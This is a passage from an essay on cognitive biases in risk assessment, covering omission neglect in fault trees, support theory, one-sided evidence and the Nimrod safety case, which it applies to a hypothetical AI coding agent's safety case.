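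Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may instead assign the missing causes to the branches that remain. The branches are ambiguous, so someone who thinks of worn spark plugs but finds no ignition branch may put them under "other engine problems". The catch-all then gets a small share even though the person has forgotten nothing.

A third possibility is that people trust whoever drew the tree. The instructions told readers of the pruned trees that the chart showed "three major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. A reader could reasonably conclude that anything missing from the chart was minor, and so give the catch-all a low figure.

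Only forgetting clearly supports the second premise. An assessor who puts a missing hazard under another heading still counts its risk, even if nobody has dealt with that hazard properly. An assessor who trusts a safety case's writers may be right to, depending on how carefully those writers searched for hazards.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and trust. They measured availability by having people generate causes of a failure, which shows what comes to mind. They measured ambiguity by observing how people sorted causes into categories, which shows whether a cause ends up under a branch the tree's designers didn't intend. They tested trust by varying the credibility of the cover story that came with the tree.

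Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability was a broad threat to judgments of likelihood. Ambiguity in a fault tree's causes or categories added to the error when the designer had not removed it. Participants had clear expectations about what makes a fault tree trustworthy, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to those expectations.

The result on trust may not hold outside the laboratory. Readers of a real safety case know who wrote it, and often know that specialists spent months on it. If they infer that the list is nearly complete, trust would add to the effect of forgetting. That extra confidence would be warranted or not depending on the writers' record. The warfarin teams' faith in their own lists suggests that writers are poor judges of how complete a list is.

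The 1978 figures fit Russo and Kolzow's mixed verdict. If re-sorting had been the main cause among students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the vaguest surviving branch, "other engine problems", should have grown most. It grew by about half, slightly less in proportion than the battery and fuel branches. The mechanics' figure for the fuel system, by contrast, more than doubled, while their figure for the battery rose by less than a fifth. This could be because they filed some ignition faults under fuel, or it could be chance, since there were only 29 mechanics.

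### Expertise and ease of recall

Knowing more about a subject reduces the error but doesn't remove it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment (2000)* reports four experiments on pruned lists of causes. In the first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. This agrees with the comparison between mechanics and students. Dubé-Rioux and Russo had earlier found the same bias in managers.

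In the second experiment, some participants had to come up with more reasons for the failure than others. Those who produced more reasons gave the catch-all a smaller share. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the catch-all gets too little because few examples come to mind. Thinking of many reasons was hard, and the participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare.

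The third and fourth experiments indicated that this depends on how much people know. Those who knew relatively little about the subject relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while those who knew more relied on the reasons themselves. If two assessors each spent an hour trying to think of hazards that the coding agent's list omits, and each found three, the one who knows such agents well might reason that three serious omissions in an hour is a bad sign. The other might mainly remember how hard it was to find a third, and become more confident in the list.

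Expertise may help less with frontier AI than it does with cars. A mechanic with 15 years of experience has seen thousands of cars fail, including many with faulty ignitions. An expert on language models may understand how developers train and test them, but has seen few serious incidents, and none involving a model that hasn't been deployed yet. It isn't clear whether the better-informed participants were more accurate because they had seen more failures or because they understood how cars work.

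### The pull towards equal shares

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis (2005)* offers a fourth explanation. People dividing 100% among several categories may begin by giving each the same share, and then adjust too little for what they know about the differences. Their answers are then biased towards an equal split among whatever categories the question names. The paper's five studies found this bias with separate events and with continuous quantities. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who draw up such questions as part of their work, also showed it.

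The paper argues that forgetting, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully account for this pattern. But a pull towards equal shares cannot fully account for the car experiment either. An equal split among the four branches of a pruned tree gives the catch-all 25%. If students believed that the missing causes and other problems came to 46.8%, and this pull distorted their answers, they should have given a figure between 25% and 46.8%, but they gave 14.0%. All three groups with a pruned tree gave the catch-all less than an equal share, so something else, probably forgetting, must have reduced it as well.

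A recent test of the tendency to give each possibility an equal share of the probability was much larger than the fault-tree studies. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online for a preregistered repeat of four studies from 2003. These studies used questions rather than fault trees, and varied the wording to suggest different numbers of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven.

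In one of the original studies, participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged how likely a job candidate was to succeed. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested one possibility for each candidate. Ding and Feldman replicated this effect and most of the others on judgments of probability, though the effects were weaker than in 2003. In the one original study where participants made a choice instead of stating a probability, 23% chose the riskier option under one wording and 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that result.

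The result on choices did not replicate, which is a reason for caution in applying these experiments to safety cases. An assessor has to approve or reject a system as well as estimate its risk, and a distorted estimate might not change the decision, particularly if the decision depends on other things.

If assessors tend towards equal shares, a catch-all row would also be useful in a hazard table. If the coding agent's table had a fifth row for "all other hazards", an assessor who started from equal shares would first give that row 20% of the risk. That would still be far too low if the four listed hazards make up only 40% of the total. The actual table has no such row, so an assessor who starts from the listed categories may give unlisted hazards no share at all.

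### Missing information about products

Consumer research has found that people often overlook missing information when they evaluate products, as they do with fault trees. David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and their colleagues call this tendency omission neglect. People often form strong opinions from the few attributes they are given, as though the description were complete. Their opinions tend to become more moderate when something alerts them to the gap, such as a second product with a fuller description.

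This work suggests that people also overlook omissions outside diagrams of causes and tasks in which the answers must add up to 100. The comparison with safety is loose, though, because a missing fact about a camera might be good or bad, while a missing pathway to harm can only add to the risk. A careful shopper who notices a gap becomes less certain but doesn't necessarily think less of the camera. An assessor who notices one should become less certain and also raise the risk estimate.

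### Shares of blame and the chance of failure

In the main car experiment, the failure had already happened. The students divided the blame for 100 delays, and their answers could not change that total. An assessor of the coding agent has to judge the total itself.

Forgetting unlisted hazards could make the assessor's estimate of the total risk too low, depending on how the assessor reaches it. Suppose the assessor accepts the company's figure of 0.1% for each of the four listed hazards and then adds something for the rest. Forgetting unlisted hazards makes that addition too small, and therefore the total too low. Suppose instead that the assessor starts from the rate at which similar agents at other companies have caused serious incidents, which is 2% a year. Forgetting unlisted hazards might then lead the assessor to blame the four listed ones for the whole 2%. The company would spend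 its money on the wrong precautions, but the estimate of the total would be unaffected.

Relative and absolute judgments can even move in opposite directions. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read a manufacturer's leaflet, written for either patients or doctors, about an unnamed drug (an oral contraceptive). Readers of the patients' leaflet thought that users were 5.1 times as likely as non-users to die from blood clots, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought they were 2.5 times as likely. Yet readers of the patients' leaflet estimated the overall death rate at one in 40,000, and readers of the doctors' leaflet estimated it at one in 2,000. The patients' leaflet gave some typical death rates, which showed its readers how small the absolute risk was.

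A second study in the 1978 research tested absolute frequency. The researchers found the same neglect of missing branches. They also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This result matters more to the second premise than the better-known one about the catch-all, because it concerns the quantity an assessor has to estimate. Slovic and colleagues report only the direction of the difference, not its size.

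This result can also be explained in two ways. The people with the pruned tree may have forgotten some causes and estimated too low, or the people with the full tree may have estimated too high because seeing six named ways for a car to fail made failure seem more common than it is. The comparison cannot separate these explanations without the true rate of starting failures or a group that saw no tree. It does show that an assessor who reads a shorter list is likely to give a lower estimate than one who reads a longer list for the same system, but not that either would be more confident than someone who had read no list.

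A safety review differs from the experiment in other ways that could reduce or increase neglect. The students had no particular reason to look for gaps, whereas a good reviewer is looking for them. But the researchers removed causes that any driver would have recognised, and told readers that the list was probably incomplete. A reviewer of an AI system may face hazards that nobody has described, which can't come to mind however hard the reviewer thinks. Each row of a safety case also comes with a reassuring answer, unlike the branches of the car's tree.

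If assessors of the coding agent accepted the listed risk of 0.4% and made errors as large as the students' and mechanics', they would underestimate the total risk by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The mechanics judged their list 79% complete, which implies a total of 0.51%, when their answer should have been 56%, which implies 0.72%. The agent passes either way. With the error made by the students whose list lacked the battery, fuel and other-engine branches, assessors would put the total at 0.52% when it should be 1.03%, and would approve an agent that should fail.

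## When listing hazards makes risk seem higher, and when lower

An assessor who forgets unlisted hazards could still reach a sound estimate of the total risk by overrating the listed ones. Psychologists have found that people, even physicians and options traders, often judge an event more likely when its particular forms are listed.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), meaning the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. When someone weighs *A* against an alternative *B*, and exactly one of them must be true, the judged probability of *A* is

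P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

The theory also assumes that a general description has no more support than a list of its parts. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of homicide, which must be by an acquaintance or by a stranger:

*s*(homicide) ≤ *s*(homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger) ≤ *s*(by an acquaintance) + *s*(by a stranger).

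A list can remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked and draw more of their attention to those they already had in mind. A manager asked how likely the coding agent is to cause "a serious incident" might therefore give a lower figure than one asked about lost data, security flaws, hidden instructions and leaked keys. But the first manager's figure should be higher, because "a serious incident" also covers hazards outside those four.

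Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Participants read that a college student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and were told one course the student had taken. They then judged the chance of each major separately. The researchers mixed up the questions so that participants would not make their answers add up to 100%. The four chances should total 100%, but only seven participants gave answers that totaled 100% or less.

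This happens because someone judging economics weighs it against "not economics", and gives the three unnamed majors less support than if they were named. Suppose that all four majors have equal support, and that people halve the support for those not named. They would then give each major a 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40% chance, for a total of 160%.

Totals were higher for courses that social science students usually take, such as statistics, than for French literature or physics. Koehler and colleagues infer that the more evidence people see for one possibility, the less they think about its alternatives. If this carries over to safety documents, a red-team catalogue should raise estimates of risk more than a safety case does, because the catalogue's successful attacks make each hazard look plausible, while a safety case presents evidence against each hazard.

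### Physicians and unnamed diagnoses

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern in physicians. They gave 52 experts at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and asked each to judge the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live for between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live for more than ten years. These add up to 164%, and each was higher than the rate in the medical literature.

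The researchers tested whether people overrate whatever they are asked about by giving the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, whereas overrating would have pushed the total above 100%. People overrated an outcome only when its alternative combined several unnamed outcomes.

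Another experiment shows how unpacking and omission neglect are related. Researchers told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Some saw a list with two diagnoses, gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, and the catch-all "none of the above". Others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave the catch-all a probability of 50%, while those with the long list gave the catch-all and the three added diagnoses a combined 69%. Doctors with the short list therefore treated it as 50% complete, although the other group gave the same two diagnoses only 31%.

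The doctors overlooked less than the students given pruned fault trees, but they made the same kind of error. People judge a possibility to be more likely when it is named than when it is left unnamed. The evidence that hazard lists can make people too cautious is therefore also evidence that people neglect what the lists omit.

Redelmeier and colleagues also found an effect on decisions. They described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. For half, the description ended by saying that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the rest, it named sinusitis and four other conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Sinusitis doesn't usually call for a brain scan. Of the students who saw only that diagnosis, 20% wanted one, compared with 32% of those who saw all five. The longer list made the students more cautious, which is the best evidence here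 that a hazard list could lead an assessor to reject a system.

The students may have taken the mention of a skull infection as a hint that it was plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that hints cannot explain all their results, because the heart-attack experts knew that other physicians were judging the other outcomes. That argument doesn't apply to the students and the brain scan. Readers of a safety case may also be right to treat a listed hazard as a hint, because developers usually list a hazard when they have some reason to worry about it.

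### Safeguards on the same page

The brain-scan description listed dangers but no safeguards. A safety case lists both, and support theory predicts that listing safeguards will lower the estimated risk. *Support Theory* reports experimental evidence that an event's judged probability rises when researchers unpack the event and falls when they unpack its alternative.

In an invented example, an assessor's support for "a serious incident" is 1 and support for "no serious incident" is 9, so the judged risk is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. A list of hazards doubles the support for an incident, raising the judged risk to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%. A list of safeguards then doubles the support for safety from 9 to 18, and the judged risk returns to 2/(2 + 18) = 10%. If the safeguards had tripled the support for safety instead, the judged risk would have fallen to about 7%, below the original 10%.

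Some of this fall may be warranted, because it is relevant for an assessor to learn that the coding agent works behind a firewall. But the theory implies that naming the firewall would lower the estimate even for an assessor who already knew about it, just as naming a familiar hazard would raise it.

The theory doesn't predict which list will have the larger effect. The coding agent's table names at least as many safeguards as hazards, and the evidence in every row favours the agent. The table could easily give a reader more new support for safety than for harm, but none of the experiments described here put hazards and safeguards on the same list.

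### Examples that make an event seem less likely

Support theory holds that replacing a general description with a list never lowers its support. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports cases where a list did lower support. The researchers gave 162 British and American students short descriptions, such as one of a cheerful eight-year-old, Sarah, who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely Sarah was to hate "some types of pets". Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

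Across seven items, each with three equivalent versions of the question, the average answer was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example, such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one, such as horses. The drop was clear when the researchers compared participants, but seven items are too few to show how widely it applies.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people judge a category by the typical cases that come to mind, and that an untypical example can displace those cases or lower their average. Reminding people of the example was not enough to produce this effect. Students who memorised a list of words that included "horses" and then answered the general question gave an average answer of 55.0%.

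*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) confirmed the pattern. Listing typical examples did not change people's probability estimates, and listing untypical ones lowered them. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease". The result carries extra weight because Rottenstreich had worked with Tversky on support theory. However, the direction depends on how plausible the examples are, and an untypical example backed by strong evidence can raise the estimate.

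Lists have raised estimates less reliably than the physicians' answers suggest. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted an increase in three problems and observed it in two. In one of those two, people judged the chance that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Their estimates were higher when the question named the two alternatives, acquittal and a hung jury, perhaps because they would otherwise have forgotten about hung juries. A hazard list should raise estimates most when it includes plausible dangers that assessors had not considered. It should raise specialists' estimates less, because they already know most of the entries.

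For specialists, detail may even make a hazard seem less likely. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that describing an event in detail could make it seem less likely, especially when people could easily think of the details unprompted. The added detail made the event harder to process, and people took this difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. An expert reading several pages about hidden instructions could react the same way.

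More varied examples can also raise probability estimates. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked Italians how likely events were, such as a businessman's trip to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Other participants saw the more varied set of Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. In an experiment with 494 people about illnesses and cars, the average estimate was about 66% with varied examples and 60% with similar ones. The varied examples led people to think of items from slightly more categories, but this did not explain the difference.

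The coding agent's four hazards are similar, since all are familiar computer security problems. Adding over-reliance by engineers and billing errors to the list would probably raise the estimate, and would prompt the assessor to consider a wider range of failures.

Separate probability judgments sometimes add up to less than 100% rather than more, as Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. In one case, some people judged the chance that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged the chance of the reverse. The two averages added up to less than 100%, probably because most people know little that favours either answer. Assessors may be in a similar position with new AI hazards, for which they can recall few precedents.

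### Averaging instead of adding

The coding agent's table gives each hazard a yearly chance of 0.1%. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) reported that listing small probabilities this way can make the total seem smaller. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024), Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves repeated their work and examined why the effect happens.

Participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group learned that a single kind of flea caused all the infections. The other group learned that seven kinds did, each with a chance of around 8%. Both groups then marked the total chance of infection on a slider without numbers. The correct answer was always 58%, but the group that saw seven small probabilities gave lower answers than the first group. In a repeat with about 400 people, the gap was 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a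 medium to large effect.

Most people who saw seven kinds of flea still answered close to 58%. A minority pulled the average down with very low answers, and some of them had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. When participants first solved an addition problem of the same form, the effect disappeared for fleas but only shrank in a similar scenario about pollen. Ingendahl and colleagues conclude that mistakes in handling the numbers explain only part of the effect.

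The gap was larger when the list was longer and did not state a total. In a scenario about vitamin deficiency, 21 pathways with chances of 2% to 8% added up to 96%. People who saw this list gave answers 1.4 standard deviations below those of people who saw a single pathway with a 96% chance. A pie chart reduced the gap to 0.9 standard deviations.

An assessor who averaged the coding agent's four rows would put the listed risk at 0.1% instead of 0.4%. Professional reviewers may be less likely to make this mistake, especially if the document states the total. But risk registers often rate each hazard in words, such as "unlikely", which a reader can't add up. If thirty independent hazards each have a 5% chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 79%, but someone who sees "unlikely" in all thirty rows might conclude that an incident is unlikely.

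Averaging could also explain why adding minor hazards to a list of major ones makes the hazards seem less severe overall. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017), 804 Americans listened to a commercial for an antidepressant. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard it without the three seconds that named three minor side effects. Those who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe overall, although they remembered more of the major ones.

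Sivanathan and Kakkar found the same with printed advertisements and a one-page table of benefits and harms. When they pooled their studies, with 2,855 participants, the average effect was fairly small, at 0.29 standard deviations. The effect disappeared when they printed the major side effects in large red type. This fits the idea that people average the items, because the emphasis would lead them to give the major side effects more weight.

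These participants rated severity, not probability. Listing the minor side effects had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drugs, so it might not change a decision. The study compared a longer list with a shorter one, so it doesn't show that people would have been more worried with no list. Still, it suggests that the coding agent's owners could make their four hazards look less serious by adding rows for untidy comments and overspending on computing.

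### Equal shares on both sides

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that people tend to spread probability evenly across the options they are given, which psychologists call "partition dependence". This can raise an estimate of total risk if a question divides harm into more options than safety, or lower it if safety has more options.

In a hypothetical example, an assessor believes that the coding agent has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, but the assessor's answer gives 98% weight to that belief and 2% to an equal split among the options on the form. If the options are "incident" and "no incident", the equal split puts the chance of an incident at 50%, and the answer is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2.0%. If the form divides "incident" into four hazards, four of the five options are harmful, and the answer rises to about 2.6%. If it divides "no incident"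 into four safe outcomes and leaves "incident" whole, the answer falls to about 1.4%.

Partition dependence may account for part of what Redelmeier and colleagues found. If the doctors had divided the probability equally among the options, they would have given gastroenteritis 33% on the three-option list and 17% on the six-option list. They gave it 31% and 16%. But partition dependence can't be the whole explanation, because they gave ectopic pregnancy only 19% on the three-option list and 15% on the six-option list.

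*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove partition dependence. How the form divides up the hazards may influence an assessor who answers "between 0.5% and 2%" as much as one who answers "1%".

### Which way a hazard list will push

The table below shows four features of a hazard list, or of how an assessor uses it, and the predicted effect of each on the estimate of total risk if everything else stays the same.

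| Feature | Predicted effect on the estimate | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor judges each hazard by feel and adds up the answers | Higher | Yes, with college majors and patients' prospects |
| The assessor makes one overall judgment | No fixed direction; lower if each hazard comes with its own small probability | Yes, with fleas, pollen and vitamins |
| The hazards are typical and serious | Little change, or higher if they are news to the assessor | Yes, with everyday events |
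| The hazards are untypical or minor | Usually lower | Yes for untypical examples; for minor ones, only on severity |
| The list gives hazards without safeguards | Higher | In part, with students deciding on a brain scan |
| The list gives safeguards as well | Lower than with hazards alone | Only separately, never on one list |
| The list has a catch-all category | Higher than without one, but still too low | Only for the catch-all's share, not for the total |
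| The list has no catch-all category | Lower | No |

A safety case like the coding agent's describes safeguards, has no catch-all category and gives each hazard a small probability, all of which should lower readers' estimates of the risk. Its hazards are typical and serious, which should make little difference to a specialist but could alarm a newcomer. A risk register often mixes minor hazards with major ones and gives each a countermeasure, so it should also lower estimates. A red-team catalogue that records attacks without fixes could well make readers too cautious.

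The third premise is that this upward tendency does not cancel the neglect of what is missing. That can't be justified by assuming the upward effect is small. The heart-attack experts' answers were inflated by a factor of 1.64 in total, while the people with pruned fault trees made errors that would lead assessors to underestimate total risk by a factor of 1.4 to 2. In some cases, the two errors would roughly cancel.

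But that would be a coincidence, because the inflation depends on how the document describes the hazards and how plausible they look, and neither tracks how much risk the list omits. Suppose assessors inflate the coding agent's listed risk by the same factor, from 0.4% to 0.66%, and then allow for unlisted hazards as the mechanics did, by treating the list as 79% complete. They would estimate a total risk of 0.83%. If the list in fact covers 56% of the risk, the total is 0.71% and they are slightly too cautious. If it covers 39%, the total is 1.03% and they approve an agent that should fail.

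Assessors of a safety case also have less room to overestimate the listed risks, because each row comes with a figure or a test result. The teams who analysed antibiotics at the English hospital trust had no such figures for most failures, and they overestimated how often these would happen. The third premise is therefore plausible for safety cases that give a countermeasure for every hazard they list, although the evidence comes from studies involving students, patients' prospects and drug advertisements. The premise is less plausible for registers without countermeasures, and least plausible for a catalogue of unfixed failures read by someone who had assumed the system was harmless.

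## How a one-sided safety argument affects its authors and reviewers

Unlike the fault trees in the 1978 experiments, a safety case is an argument for its top claim. The fourth premise is that this difference makes people neglect missing hazards even more. The closest laboratory evidence comes from mock lawsuits in which people heard only one side.

### Judging a lawsuit after hearing one side

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) gave students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a union official sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to staff on the shop floor. About a quarter of the students read both sides' arguments in every dispute. The rest read only the basic facts of the first two disputes, and the facts plus one side's arguments for the other four.

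All the students predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides would find for the plaintiff. They also gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence.

The researchers made the gap in the evidence obvious by repeatedly telling the students that the 20 jurors had read both sides and that each student saw one side, chosen at random. A reader could have guessed most of the missing arguments, which added no new facts.

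| What the student had read | Predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90% range, in votes | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Facts and the plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Facts and the defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Facts and both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students who had read only one side leaned towards it. They were also slightly more confident than students who had read both sides, giving ranges about 6% narrower. They should have been less confident, because they had to guess the missing arguments as well as the jurors' reactions. Their predictions were less accurate when they had read only the plaintiff's side, and equally accurate when they had read only the defendant's.

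The first row of the table is relevant to whether a safety case makes assessors more confident than no safety case. Students were slightly more confident after reading one side's arguments than after reading none. But they always judged the disputes without arguments first, and their ranges narrowed from case to case, so practice may explain the difference.

In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver closing arguments of nearly four minutes each. Students who heard both sides predicted 9.9 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 12.6 for those who heard only the plaintiff's side and 7.7 for those who heard only the defendant's. The ranges were again about 8% narrower for students who heard only one side.

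One-sided evidence therefore affected the estimate much more than it affected the stated confidence. Hearing only the plaintiff's side raised the plaintiff's predicted share of the votes from about 50% to 63%, which multiplies the odds by 1.7. If a safety case reduced the odds of an incident by the same factor, an assessor who would otherwise put the coding agent's risk at 1.5% would put it at about 0.9% and approve the agent. The effect on the assessor could easily be smaller, because the effect in the disputes was largest where the two sides were evenly matched and small where the jurors nearly all agreed.

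Brenner and colleagues also looked at why the students leaned towards the side they had heard. They gave 149 Stanford students one side of each of two disputes, and asked half of them to rate the other side's likely strength before predicting the vote. Predictions differed by 7.1 votes depending on which side the student had read, but by 2.7 among those asked to rate the other side first. These students expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker than the one they had read. Evidently, students leaned towards the side they had read because they hadn't thought much about the missing arguments until asked, not because they had a low opinion of them.

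Most of these students (60%) also said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides. That answer is sensible, but students in the earlier experiments were less confident when they had seen both sides. An assessor's statement that "no list is ever complete" may be as poor a guide to how much the assessor allows for what is missing.

A lawsuit always has another side, and anyone can imagine roughly what it will argue, but a reviewer of a safety case can't be sure that a serious unlisted hazard exists.

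Brenner and colleagues think people's confidence depends mainly on how consistent the information is. They point to studies by Peterson and Pitz in which people predicted how many games a baseball team would win in a season. Conflicting facts about a team, such as good pitching and poor hitting, generally made people less certain. The evidence in a safety case is usually consistent, because the author chose it to support one conclusion. All four rows of the coding agent's table favour the agent, and the table omits the hazards that might have conflicted with them.

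### Explaining why a claim might be true

Safety case authors have to construct one side of the argument, not just read it. Derek Koehler, a psychologist who helped develop support theory, reviewed experiments on this kind of task in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He found that people who explain why something might be true, or imagine that it is, become more confident that it is.

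Edward Hirt and Keith Markman describe the usual design of these experiments. Researchers ask some participants to explain how a hypothetical outcome could come about, then ask them and a control group, which wasn't given this task, how likely the outcome is. The participants who explained the outcome rate it as more likely. Being asked to explain it is no evidence that it will happen, because the researchers chose the outcome. Tešić and Hahn, in a later paper on explanations, describe the effect as a consistent finding.

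Koehler argues people do the task by temporarily assuming the claim is true and checking how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they think about the problem and weigh the evidence, and what further information they look for, so they give less credit to the alternatives.

This could happen to the engineer who writes the coding agent's row on leaks. The engineer starts from the claim that the agent does not leak keys and looks for reasons to support it. The firewall is a good reason. Three months of clean logs then look like confirmation, although the logs would be just as clean if the agent had copied a key into a file that the company has yet to publish. If the engineer wanted more evidence, they would naturally scan more logs.

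According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat a claim as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. Checking whether the steps of a safety case fit together may therefore make a reviewer more confident that the system is safe. Writing a case that the system is dangerous may likewise make the writer more confident that it is dangerous, which is one reason to commission such cases.

These experiments show that explaining a claim raises belief in it, but not that the resulting belief is too strong. An author who began with exaggerated fears could end up closer to the truth. Engineers also learn a lot about a system while writing its safety case, whereas participants who explain a hypothetical outcome mostly draw on what they already know.

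### More evidence and more confidence

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, and length itself may make people more confident. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one, experts on college football predicted the results of games (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues think people can use only a limited amount of information well and do not allow for this when they judge how confident to be.

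More information can reduce accuracy. In a betting experiment described in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names earned less money than fans who did not. They still believed that knowing the names had improved their predictions.

In the fault-tree experiments, added detail about the causes of a breakdown barely changed how people divided the blame. That is compatible with these results, because a person can become more confident in an answer without changing it. Suppose the coding agent's owners run 50,000 trial tasks instead of 5,000 and again see no destructive command. An assessor should become more confident about the first row of the table. The extra trials provide almost no evidence about over-reliance by engineers or keys in published files, so they should hardly affect the assessor's confidence about the total. Tsai and colleagues' results suggest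 that this confidence will rise anyway.

Real reviewers can ask for the information they want, whereas these participants had only what the researchers gave them. Reviewers waste this advantage if they ask only for more evidence about the listed hazards.

### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Safety engineers have debated the same problem. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-known critic of safety cases, set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts her objection that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because their authors look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

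Leveson is also concerned about reviewers. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her as suggesting that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when it should be their adversary. Ladkin (2014) replied in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* by asking why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aviation designs do not suffer badly from the same bias.

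Part of the answer may be that these engineers are very good at checking the hazards they have listed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier step of making sure that the requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic system pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, a hazard the manufacturer had not dealt with properly. This record doesn't show that confirmation bias caused the failures, but they occurred at the step where an incomplete or careless hazard analysis would do damage.

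Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputed the paper and singled out this "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules. Comparing offshore platforms that have safety cases with similar platforms that follow prescriptive rules would be more informative.

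Rae and another safety researcher, Rob Alexander, have described a related problem that they call "probative blindness". It occurs when safety work makes people more confident even though it had no real chance of changing their minds about whether the system is safe. People can detect it by asking what result would have led to a different decision. The coding agent's auditors found three minor flaws in 400 changes. If the company would have responded to 40 serious flaws by fixing them and leaving the rating at 0.1%, the audit could never have counted against the agent. In that case, the audit may still have been useful for getting some flaws fixed, but it gave the company no reason to be more confident in the rating.

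### The Nimrod safety case

Both sides of this debate refer to the loss of a British military aircraft, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped into a compartment in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the background to the accident.

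The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the ministry did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. The ministry's project team subsequently rated H73 "Tolerable", and such a fire later destroyed XV230. Army Technology reports that the team's leader later explained that they had graded an explosion in the duct's compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to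 further action.

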